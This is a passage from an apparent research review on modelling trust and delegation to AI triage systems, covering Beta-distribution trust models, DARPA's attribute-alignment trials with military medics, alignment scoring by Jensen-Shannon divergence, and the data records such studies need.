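Before each task, participants said how their estimate would change if the AI's first answer was right or wrong. The researchers used these predictions to infer the starting values α₀ and β₀ for each person and task, and calculated how far the Beta rule would move the estimate after each result. On average, participants moved their estimates in the same direction as the rule but only 0.52 times as far. For example, with α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2, the rule raises the estimate from 50 to 60 after one correct answer, but the average participant would raise it only to about 55.

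Other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave similar values, from 0.47 to 0.49. Measurement problems may still explain some of the gap. People may not know how they would react to a hypothetical result, and random errors in the calculated benchmark would make participants look less responsive than they were.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every ten points by which someone's estimate was higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher (a coefficient of 0.296). The researchers regarded a complete reset as the rational response because the tasks were unrelated. In ordinary use, some carryover may be sensible, since an AI that is good at one task may be more likely to be good at another. Carryover misled people here because the experiment set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

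Stable differences between people also affected the starting point. Each additional point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation was associated with a first estimate 8.4 points higher. A Beta model could use scores from such a questionnaire to set α₀ and β₀ before a medic has any experience with a system.

The delegation results support Lee and Moray's use of both trust and self-confidence, but not a sharp switch when one exceeds the other. In the statistical model that included both measures, each ten-point rise in the estimate of the AI's accuracy multiplied the odds of delegation by about 1.21, while each ten-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. A person with a 50% chance of delegating would move to about 55% in the first case and 46% in the second. The two coefficients (1.92 and −1.54) are close in size compared with their standard errors (0.32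 and 0.34), although the researchers call beliefs about the AI's accuracy the primary driver.

These results suggest that the two medics in the Beta example would behave much more alike than the strict rule predicts. If the medic with an expected trust of 0.56 delegated half the time, the one with 0.71 would delegate about 58% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats a belief about accuracy as trust and applies results from online tasks to triage. Still, it suggests that a model should predict a probability of delegation rather than a yes or no.

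### Where experience-based models work

These models suit tasks in which people see each result soon after the decision and the machine's performance stays stable. Alarm systems, drones that detect objects and factory controllers often meet both conditions. Researchers can then estimate trust from the machine's log and ask people for a rating only occasionally. Asking less often reduced accuracy in Guo and Yang's study, where the average error rose from 0.059 with a rating after every two trials to 0.085 with one after every 25.

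The log must also match what the person noticed. A medic who overlooks a bad ranking has no reason to trust the system less, but the model will still add a failure to β. The basic Beta model also treats all failures alike, whether the system swaps two casualties with minor injuries or ranks a dying casualty last. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite research showing that people lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than at a difficult one.

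Feedback may arrive late or not at all. If a casualty's outcome becomes known only after three weeks, the medic will have made many more choices before the model can use it to update its estimate of her trust. If she keeps a task for herself, she may never learn how the system would have handled it. Participants in the belief-updating study saw the AI's answer even when they had not delegated, which rarely happens in practice. Without that information, a medic who loses trust after a few early failures may stop delegating and never see the evidence that would change her mind.

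Updates to the system cause a different problem, because old results may no longer be relevant. Suppose a medic starts at α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2 with equal weights, and sees 100 rankings, of which 60 are good. Her expected trust is about 0.60. The developer then improves the system, and 19 of the next 20 rankings are good. The Beta model raises her trust only to about 0.65, even though she may have read about the improvement or noticed it.

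Researchers could let old evidence fade by multiplying α and β by 0.9 before adding each new result. With a weight of one per result, the estimate would then rise from about 0.60 to about 0.91 over 20 rankings at the new accuracy. But even after years of good service, a single failure could lower it from 0.90 to 0.81, which conflicts with the finding that trust stabilises. If researchers know when the system was updated, resetting part of the count at that point may be better.

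Disputed outcomes are the hardest to handle, because someone has to decide what the model counts as a success. Suppose two medics review the same ten rankings. One wants to save as many lives as possible and approves of eight, while the other gives priority to the most severely injured and approves of five. Neither has made a medical error, but with the same starting values and equal weights, their expected trust would be 0.71 and 0.50.

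## Modelling trust that comes from shared priorities

When two medics disagree about which rankings are good, a model that counts successes and failures needs a separate tally for each medic. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme model the medics' priorities instead. DARPA's *In the Moment* explains that most research on aligning AI with people deals with low-stakes uses such as chat, where the main aim is to prevent offensive or harmful behaviour. The programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree and aligns the AI with one person at a time.

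The hypothesis is that people delegate such decisions more readily to an AI whose choices show the same decision-making attributes as their own. The degree of resemblance is the AI's attribute alignment with that person. A simple statistical version of the hypothesis is

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A*,

where *P* is the probability that the person delegates, *A* is the alignment score and *b*₁ is positive if the hypothesis is right. This model can tell two AI systems apart before the medic has seen the outcome of a single decision. But it works only if her attributes are stable enough to measure and she cares whether the AI shares them.

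### Choosing attributes and writing probes

The programme's most recent published trial used four attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) defines them as the extent to which someone prioritises certain patients or aims. The example probes in the table are invented.

| Attribute | What it measures | Example of a probe |
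|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Weight given to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the driver who caused a crash or the passenger he injured |
| Affiliation focus | Weight given to a patient's connection with the medic's own unit | Treat a soldier from her unit or one she has never met |
| Personal safety | Weight given to the medic's own safety | Reach a casualty under fire or wait for the shooting to stop |
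| Search or stay | Preference for looking for more patients over treating the current one | Leave a patient who is nearly stable or finish treating him |

A probe reveals an attribute only if the attribute conflicts with something else. If the soldier from the medic's own unit is also the more badly wounded, researchers can't infer her affiliation focus from her choosing him. They can instead make the stranger's injuries gradually worse from one probe to the next and note when she switches to him. The worse his injuries must be before she switches, the stronger her affiliation focus, and if she never switches, it is very strong.

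Cohn and colleagues assume that an attribute can stay the same while behaviour changes. In their example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible starts with patients who are likely to survive, then turns to the critical cases once she has saved enough of the others. This assumption is plausible, but researchers could easily use it to excuse any inconsistent answer. They can avoid this by stating in advance which changes would count as evidence against a stable attribute.

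### Building a profile with kernel density estimation

Suppose experts score a medic's answers to six affiliation probes from 0 (no preference for her own unit) to 1 (a strong preference), and she gets 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Her average is 0.65. A colleague who scores 0.65 on every probe has the same average but is much more predictable.

Cohn and colleagues preserve this difference by representing each attribute as a probability distribution. They estimate the distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve over each score and adds the curves together:

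*f*(*x*) = [1 / (*n* × *h*)] × sum over all *i* of *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*).

Here *n* is the number of answers, *x*ᵢ is the score for answer *i*, *K* is the bell curve and *h* is its width. With *h* = 0.1, the medic's estimated density is about 2.2 at a score of 0.7, 0.2 at 0.4 and 0.7 at 0.2. Her profile therefore has a tall peak where most of her answers lie and a small one for the exception. (A density can exceed 1 because probability corresponds to the area under the curve rather than its height.)

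The researcher chooses the width *h*, and with so few answers the choice greatly affects the profile. If *h* is 0.3, the small peak disappears and the profile becomes a single broad hump. The exception may have been a careless click or a sign that the medic treats some kinds of case differently, and six answers are too few to tell which.

In a small internal test, Cohn and colleagues compared these distributions with profiles that used a single number. With single numbers, alignment scores fell between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that the researchers had written to match perfectly. The team adopted distributions because they spread the scores out. A wider spread makes a link with trust easier to detect, but it does not by itself show that the profiles are accurate, because random error also spreads scores.

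### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues compare a person's profile with an AI's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For profiles *P* and *Q*, the calculation starts with their average, *M*, and measures how far each profile is from it:

*JSD* = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where *p*, *q* and *m* are the probabilities that *P*, *Q* and *M* give to the same category. The result is 0 bits if the profiles are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap at all.

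For a worked example, divide the affiliation scores into low, middle and high. A medic gives low answers 20% of the time, middle answers 30% and high answers 50%, so her profile is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An AI has the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Their average is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and the sum for the medic is

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) ≈ −0.161 + 0 + 0.257 = 0.096.

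The AI's profile is the mirror image of the medic's, so its sum is the same and the divergence is about 0.096 bits. A second AI with the profile (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) would diverge from the medic's profile by only about 0.011 bits.

Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives an alignment score of about 0.90 for the first AI and about 0.99 for the second. The first AI scores 0.90 even though it leans in the opposite direction from the medic. Researchers should therefore use such scores to compare systems, and should not treat a score like 0.90 as good in itself.

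The divergence also compares only how often each kind of answer occurs. If the medic favours her own unit in half the probes and the AI does so only in the other half, their profiles are identical and their divergence is zero, even though they disagree on every probe. A researcher who wants to know whether a medic will accept an AI's decisions should also count how often the two choose the same option on the same probe.

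### Setting an AI to match a person

Researchers next need an AI whose priorities they can adjust. Cohn and colleagues used two kinds, both built by a partner team. One was a language model that drew on official triage guidance and received different instructions and example cases for high and low levels of an attribute. The other retrieved earlier triage decisions by decision-makers with the required profile and adapted them to the new case.

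*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a software company in the programme, describes another method. Using a few worked examples, a language model rates how strongly each available option reflects each attribute. A separate calculation, rather than the language model, then selects the option whose ratings are closest to the person's profile.

For example, a medic has targets of 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus. A soldier from her unit has caused a crash that injured him and a stranger. The language model rates treating the soldier first at 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the stranger first at 0.9 and 0.1. The straight-line distance from her targets is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 for the soldier's option and √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99 for the stranger's, so the system treats the soldier first. For a colleague with targets of 0.9 and 0.3, the distances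 are 1.00 and 0.20, so the system treats the stranger first.

The ratings are the same for both medics, so the language model can rate the options once and the system can reuse those ratings for any target, as *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Serving many users then takes little extra computation, and a reviewer can check the final step by hand. However, a bad rating would affect every user's decisions.

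Always choosing the closest option also makes an AI more consistent than the person it imitates. Suppose a medic's target is 0.6 and her two options are always rated 0.1 and 0.9. The AI will always pick the second. If she picks it 60% of the time, her profile would diverge from the AI's by about 0.24 bits, which is more than the two opposed profiles above diverge from each other. An AI that chose at random in the same proportions as the medic would match her profile better, but she might find it strange for her assistant to choose between two wounded people at random.

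In the trial by McVay and colleagues, aligned systems came significantly closer to their targets than a baseline AI on all four attributes, and also on targets that combined all four in the proportions found in real participants. The result held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Kitware's method can therefore change an AI's apparent priorities, but these results don't show whether people trust the AI more.

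### The early trials

Cohn and colleagues first gave three written triage scenarios to ten people, some of them medical professionals. Experts scored the answers for willingness to deny care, concern for patients' later quality of life and commitment to the mission. The answers formed clusters, which the researchers interpreted as distinct styles of decision-making. Because only ten people took part, the clusters could easily look different in another group.

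The trial with 32 practitioners tested whether they trusted deciders more when their priorities aligned. Participants saw decisions by anonymous deciders and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it. The researchers did not tell them which deciders were AI systems. The profiles covered two attributes, a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover with a good quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. A trial of this size could miss a weak relationship, and Cohn and colleagues also concluded that they had used too few probes for precise profiles.

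After the team changed the scenarios, alignment on saving lives predicted trust and delegation, but results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. The team then rescored the same data with a calibration method and found that alignment on each attribute predicted trust and delegation.

The calibration method replaces fixed expert scores with evidence from a reference group. Suppose that in one probe, patient A is chosen by 80% of people with a strong preference for quality of life and 60% of people with a weak one. If the two types are equally common, choosing A raises the probability that a person has the strong preference from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%. In a better probe, where the proportions are 80% and 20%, the same choice raises it to 80%. A fixed score might treat the two choices as equally strong evidence.

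This is a sensible improvement, but the team developed it after its original scoring method gave a disappointing result for one attribute. Researchers who can try several ways of scoring the same data are more likely to find a significant link by chance. The finding for quality of life therefore needs a new trial in which the researchers choose the scoring method beforehand.

### The trial with military medical personnel

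McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency technicians, nurses or physician assistants. The analysis included 64 people.

Each participant first answered the attribute probes. The researchers then selected the available AI targets that matched the participant best and worst. Participants saw decisions by the aligned AI, the misaligned AI and a baseline AI, and rated their trust in each. The alignment score measured the relationship between a participant's answers and the AI decisions they had seen.

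| | Aligned on one attribute | Aligned on several attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 |
| Trust ratings | 189 | 256 |
| Correlation between alignment and trust | .22 | .23 |
| Approximate share of variance in trust | 4.8% | 5.3% |

People trusted the AI more when its choices resembled their own, and a link this strong would rarely appear by chance (*p* = .002 with one attribute and *p* < .001 with several). But alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, so the alignment score alone could not predict an individual medic's trust very accurately. The link would probably be weaker in ordinary use, because the study showed each participant the best and worst matches available, and two commercial triage systems might differ much less.

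Alignment also predicted which AI the participants preferred to delegate to. Each extra point on the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75, which would raise a 50% probability to about 73%. McVay and colleagues do not give the scale of the alignment score in their presentation, so it is unclear whether a one-point difference is common or rare.

Participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, which is also the programme's target for this comparison. McVay and colleagues attribute these choices to "delegators", which may mean participants who evaluated the deciders, as it does for Cohn and colleagues, rather than only people who agreed to delegate. McVay and colleagues do not report how many people would have kept the decision for themselves. A forced choice between two AI systems cannot show this, so the 85% is a preference between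 systems and not a delegation rate.

The team also tested whether the probes predict behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move around and act more freely. McVay and colleagues report that attribute scores predicted behaviours including the order in which participants treated casualties and their evacuation decisions. This suggests that the probes measure more than a habit of answering questions in a certain way, although the presentation does not show how strong these effects were.

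Two other publications support the hypothesis. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented an initial validation, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference in May 2025. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, whose title gives its main finding, appeared online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on 28 October 2025. Amy Summerville and Alice Leung worked on both the conference paper and the trial with military personnel, so these results do not all come from independent teams. A replication by researchers outside the programme would be stronger evidence.

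### When people can refuse

A study outside the programme gives some idea of how many people refuse to delegate. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, asked 132 participants to choose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic. Each patient had points for profit, severity and relationship with the clinic. Participants were told to get the highest total while keeping relationship points at least ten above profit points. If they missed that margin, the clinic would lose clients.

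After choosing, participants met a supposed collaborator, described as either a human or an automated system. They saw the point totals for the collaborator's selection but not which patients it contained. They could then keep their own selection or accept the collaborator's. Accepting a selection unseen is close to delegation.

Of the 66 participants whose collaborator had the assigned goals, 39 delegated (24 to a human and 15 to an automated collaborator) and 27 (41%) kept their own selection. Nobody delegated to a collaborator with different goals. A forced choice between two collaborators would not have recorded any of the refusals.

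However, the misaligned collaborator also missed the relationship target, so with its selection the clinic would have lost most or all of its clients. Participants could have rejected it simply for doing the task badly. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of different goals from the effect of poor performance.

It also shows why researchers should measure a person's priorities instead of assigning them. Lee found that 42 of the 132 participants adopted their own goals, and 38 of these put the most severely ill patients first, some because they considered it a moral duty. The supposedly aligned collaborator therefore did not share their priorities.

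### Whether explanations add to trust

Kitware's system produces a written reason for its rating of each option. The programme has published one experiment on whether such reasons affect trust. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues recruited 263 civilians without medical training, 218 through Reddit and the rest through a website for paid online tasks.

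Participants made choices in four written triage scenarios. They then saw an artificial decider handle similar scenarios with different patients. For instance, both versions might include a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but the child's injury would differ. The decider made either the choice equivalent to the participant's, which gave an alignment score of 1, or the opposite choice, which gave a score of 0. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically and the third received none.

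For people with the button, matching choices multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (*p* = .02), which would raise a 50% chance of giving a rating above a certain level to about 65%. The overall correlation between alignment and trust was .15 in the Reddit group and .22 in the smaller group, similar to or weaker than the correlation among military personnel. Part of the link may be circular, because the trust questionnaire included statements about whether the decider's approach matched the participant's own.

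The evidence that explanations affect trust is weak. Removing the explanation lowered the odds of higher trust by 36%, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = .10). Showing the explanation automatically instead of behind a button made almost no difference.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations helped most when the decider had already made the same choice as the participant. Their statistical model does not support this, as they found no significant evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the choices matched (*p* = .89 and .36). Having no explanation multiplied the estimated odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the choices differed but by about 0.90 when they matched, so explanations may have mattered more to people who disagreed with the decider.

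That would make sense, because someone who sees her own choice repeated may not need a reason for it. But a study would need more participants to confirm this, and medics might respond differently from civilians, since they can judge whether an explanation is medically sound.

### A comparison from human-robot teams

Research on robots shows that aligning a machine with a person's values does not always increase trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 54 students to lead a simulated soldier through a town and search 40 sites per mission for gunmen. At each site, an AI agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The robot protected the soldier but took extra time, so the best choice depended on how much a participant valued the soldier's health compared with speed.

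The agent could infer these values from choices. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a gunman, an injury counts as a loss of 10 units, and the delay from using the robot counts as a loss of 2. A participant who gives health a weight of *w* and time a weight of 1 − *w* expects to lose 0.3 × 10 × *w* by going straight in and 2 × (1 − *w*) by using the robot. Using the robot is better if *w* is above 0.4. When she uses it, the agent raises its estimate of how much she values health, while allowing for the possibility that she chose at random or merely followed its advice.

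Bhat and colleagues compared three agents. One had fixed values, another learned the participant's values but kept its own when making recommendations, and the third adopted the values it had learned. In the first experiment, the agents started with an estimate based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, they started without one.

| | Fixed values | Learns values but keeps its own | Adopts the participant's values |
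|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1), with a starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, without one | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed out of 40, with a starting estimate | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed, without one | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Agents that adopted a participant's values raised trust only in the second experiment. In the first, most participants valued health more than speed and the agents already assumed this, so adapting had little to correct. Participants said they would rather rely on the agent with fixed values than on the one that adapted, possibly because the fixed agent was more predictable.

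The size of any benefit from alignment therefore depends on what the aligned AI is compared with. If most medics in a unit share the same priorities, a single AI set to their average could earn almost as much trust as one tailored to each medic. Likewise, the 85% preference in the military trial depends on how well the baseline AI suited the participants.

Bhat and colleagues also count successes in a way that accounts for people's different priorities. Their trust model uses the Beta distribution and counts a recommendation as a success only if its result is at least as good, by the participant's own values, as the alternative's would have been. The same ranking can therefore add to α for one medic and to β for another. This requires knowing what the alternative would have led to, which is possible in a simulated town but rarely in real triage.

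### Why similarity is not competence

The main objection to building trust on shared priorities is that it can raise trust without improving performance. A medic may trust an AI because it chooses as she would, although it is no better at saving lives. In both experiments by Bhat and colleagues, team performance did not differ significantly between the three agents, even where trust rose from 0.42 to 0.65.

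Researchers in the programme answer that they want to add alignment to competence rather than replace it. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence". Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* argues that accuracy alone is not enough to earn trust when a decision involves trade-offs and incomplete information. The researchers' answer is reasonable when the choice is between two competent systems, because a medic cannot learn from an error rate whether an AI will put her unit ahead of strangers.

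The programme's answer assumes that someone has already checked the system's competence, and the published experiments do not show that users would notice if nobody had. To test this, researchers could show medics four AI systems: one competent and aligned, one competent but misaligned, one aligned but prone to medical errors, and one with both faults. If medics trusted the aligned system that makes errors more than the competent one with different priorities, alignment would be causing overtrust. If errors sharply lowered trust whatever the system's priorities, the programme's answer would be much stronger.

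People may also treat agreement as evidence of competence. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* discusses a similar effect in which people judge an AI's moral verdicts more favourably when the verdicts match their own beliefs. The paper notes that this may be motivated reasoning but can also be rational.

A person can rationally trust an AI more after it agrees with her on a factual question. Suppose a medic is right 70% of the time about whether a patient is bleeding internally, and she thinks an AI is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, a 90% accurate AI would agree with her in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases and a 60% accurate one in 54%. One agreement should therefore raise her probability that the AI is 90% accurate from 50% to 55%. But if they agree that a member of her unit should come first,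 she has learned only about the AI's priorities, and it would be a mistake to become more confident in its diagnoses.

An AI should not copy some of its user's priorities, even if copying them increases trust. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. An AI that matched the priorities of a medic with a strong affiliation focus could break this rule more consistently than she would. Cohn and colleagues propose official guidance as a limit on adaptation. In such cases, that guidance would have to override the user's profile, making the AI less aligned with its user.

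A medic may also want an AI to act differently from her. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard. She might forgive herself for running to a friend first but object to a machine that did so. The probes in these experiments mainly reveal what she would do, so researchers setting an AI's target should also ask what she would want it to do in her place.

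## Collecting the data

A trust model can use only what someone recorded at the time, so researchers need one record for each time a medic could have delegated a decision, whether or not she did. If they save only the decisions she delegated, they can count how often she delegated but can't learn what made her refuse.

### What one record must hold

The table shows an invented record from a triage exercise.

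| Field | Example | Without it, researchers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Medic 17, six years of service, 3.4 out of 5 on propensity to trust machines | Separate differences between people from changes in one person |
| Task | Scenario 12, eight casualties, two-minute limit | Separate distrust from an unusually hard case |
| Knowledge of the system | Knows it is an AI; has used version 2.1 for an hour | Tell what she thought she was judging |
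| System's output | Complete ranking, with casualty D last | Check whether the system deserved trust this time |
| Time of display | Four seconds after her choice | Distinguish delegation from adoption |
| Trust rating | 5 out of 7, before her choice | Test whether trust predicts the choice |
| Self-confidence | 4 out of 7, before her choice | Tell a trusting medic from one who doubts herself |
| Delegation choice | Delegates the ranking; manual ranking was the default | Compare handovers with refusals |
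| Takeback | Takes over after 31 seconds and moves D to first place | See how much control she gave up |
| Outcome | All eight survive; two reviewers call the system's ranking unsafe | Judge whether she should have delegated |
| Time | 14:07:22, ninth choice of the session | Reconstruct what she had already seen |

The outcome has two parts because a good result can follow a bad ranking. Here the casualties may have survived only because the medic stepped in.

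The time at which the AI's advice is shown determines which behaviour the data describe, but it is easy to leave out. In 2022 Vodrahalli and colleagues published a dataset of more than 30,000 interactions in which a person answered a question, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) explains that each answer is a number from −1 to 1. The sign shows whether the answer was right and the size shows how confident the person was, so a move from −0.4 to 0.7 is a change from a hesitant wrong answer to a fairly confident right one.

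Recording each person's answer before they see the AI's lets researchers calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes it among its reliance measures. The final answers alone don't show whether a person followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

But everyone in that dataset saw the advice before giving a final answer, so the records only show whether people adopted it. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) tested a measure of trust calibration on data from earlier experiments that have the same limitation. In one, 1,096 people used a risk-assessment tool to estimate a risk for released defendants. Another, on endoscopists' diagnoses, recorded 11 variables for each trial, including the doctor's expertise and the confidence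 of both doctor and AI. These variables still don't show which doctors would have delegated a diagnosis to the AI without seeing its advice.

Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decider was a human or an AI. This kept general attitudes to AI out of the trust ratings, but it also means we can't tell from the ratings whether the same people would delegate to a decider they knew to be an AI.

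A fixed task order can create a false trend in delegation. Participants in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* chose more delegation as the session went on, but the first 31 all saw the seven videos in the same order, so the rise might have occurred because the later videos were easier. The researchers randomised the order for the other 25 participants and adjusted for which video was shown. The odds of choosing more delegation still rose by about 24% with each task, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 53%.

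### Which fields each model needs

| Model or measure | Essential fields |
|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's time series | Trust, performance and faults on every trial, in order |
| Gao and Lee's lagging preferences | Trust and self-confidence over time, and the capability of both the system and the person |
| *OPTIMo* | Takebacks, the system's performance and changes of task |
| Guo and Yang's Beta model | Every success and failure the person saw, and some trust ratings |
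| Attribute alignment | The person's and the AI's choices on comparable probes, with the options they rejected |
| Over- and under-delegation | How the person and the system would each have handled the case |

Researchers can fill in some missing data later. Experts can rate the difficulty of old scenarios, and a team that saved the exact version of the system can run it again to recover a lost output. But researchers can't recover a medic's state of mind before a choice if they didn't record it at the time. Suppose two medics in the same scenario both rate their trust at 5, but one rates her self-confidence at 3 and delegates, while the other rates hers at 6 and doesn't. Without the self-confidence ratings, a model would receive identical inputs with opposite results and have to treat the difference as chance.

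### Labelling decisions that have no right answer

*Scenario Dataset* (2026) is an open collection of clinical triage cases that researchers can use to compare AI classifications with medical experts' decisions. When experts disagree because their priorities differ, researchers instead label each option by the decision-making attribute it expresses.

Brian Hu and his colleagues built a dataset this way in 2024 for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, and several later projects start from it. Hu's team chose six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios, each with background, a question and options that express a high or low level of an attribute.

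| Attribute | A person with a high level | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers outcomes that vary less, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
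| Moral desert | Favours patients who acted well or were not to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even by withholding care from some | 21 |

The researcher who wrote each scenario also labelled its options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The team meant the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions, but two published examples show that this is hard to achieve.

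In one example, six casualties reach a field hospital where the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. They can treat all six together, giving each patient a moderate chance of survival, or take three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the assistant's a low one. Splitting the patients is labelled as high risk aversion. Suppose the chances are 50%, 80% and 20%, and the patients' outcomes are independent. Both options save three people on average, but the variance in the number of survivors is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 for treating them together and 6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 for splitting them, so the label fits the definition. Yet a participant could easily choose equal chances because they seem more cautious or fairer, and that choice would be recorded as a taste for risk.

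In the other example, an ambulance technician has loaded a patient and then hears that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Taking the robber counts as high continuing care. But someone who unloads him may simply believe that the clerk deserves help more, which is a judgement about moral desert.

Labels like these need their own validation. A first step is to have people outside the team label the options without seeing the original labels. Suppose two reviewers label 60 options, each calls half of them "high", and they agree on 54. Their agreement is 90%, but they would reach 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

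(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

A kappa of 0.80 would show that the reviewers interpreted the definitions the same way, but not that participants choose an option because of the attribute it is labelled with. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who choose the "high" options also score high on an independent measure of the attribute. Cohn and colleagues gave participants psychometric tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules for a similar purpose.

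### What later projects added

Hu and his colleagues published scenarios and labels but no human decisions, so their dataset can be used to test whether an AI responds to a target but not whether people trust that AI. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) reran the scenarios with newer language models. They scored each model against high and low targets, so a model that gave the same answer regardless of the target would score about 50%. With a prompt describing the target, four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%, and a model specialised in human values reached 82.6%. Only three scenarios test the protocol attribute, so changing one answer would move a model's score on it by about 17 points.

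Their open-source software accepts any domain if researchers supply a structured file with at least the scenario and the possible choices. To use it for a trust study, researchers would need to add most of the fields in the record above.

*DecisionFlow* (2025) enlarged the triage dataset by having GPT-4o write ten variants of each scenario, then inspecting the results by hand and keeping the best 200. This gives more material, but variants of the same scenario aren't independent, and any ambiguity in the original may recur in all of them. *Steerable Pluralism* uses two other benchmarks in which attributes take values between 0 and 1 instead of just high or low. Researchers can use these graded labels to study which option suits a medic with a moderate preference, which they can't do with the original labels.

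### Open data from experiments with people

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year DARPA programme, used the video game Minecraft to collect data on teams. According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University generated data from 1,160 games, the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. Studies of teams are often too small because several people must be free at the same time, so the researchers ran online competitions with awards for good players.

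The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds data from three of the programme's studies. In *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 2*, Huang, Cooke and colleagues examined whether an AI could infer the state of a three-person search-and-rescue team and predict what its members would do. The data take up about 300 gigabytes. In the next study, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, AI agents also gave or withheld advice. Its data include surveys, audio, video, transcripts and a machine-readable record of players' behaviour and the state of the game. They suit research on teamwork and responses to advice, but researchers would struggle to extract delegation choices because the agents advised the players instead of taking over their decisions.

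Smaller datasets come closer to a complete record of trust and behaviour:

- The dataset from the user study *Artificial Trust Communication in a 2D grid-world* combines measures from logged decisions with questionnaires on trust and satisfaction. Artificial trust is a machine's own estimate of how far it can depend on its human partner.
- *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) comes with the AI's recommendations, participants' decisions to accept or reject them, response times and trust ratings. It covers adoption.
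- Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, released data from four experiments whose analysis plans they had registered in advance.
- *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* contains nine preregistered experiments from a project on trust in AI that makes moral decisions.

A team studying attribute alignment will probably have to collect its own data. DARPA told applicants for its 2025 research topic not to rely on government datasets and said it has no standard set of attributes.

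### How many probes a profile needs

Preliminary analyses by Cohn and colleagues suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They do not report how accurate such a profile would be, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose a medic would put her own unit first in 70% of comparable probes. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error when researchers estimate that percentage from her answers.

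| Probes | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 6 | ±37 percentage points |
| 12 | ±26 |
| 30 | ±16 |
| 50 | ±13 |

With six probes, researchers could barely distinguish a participant from a colleague with the opposite preference. But using 40 probes for each of four attributes would take two hours at 45 seconds per probe, and tired participants give careless answers.

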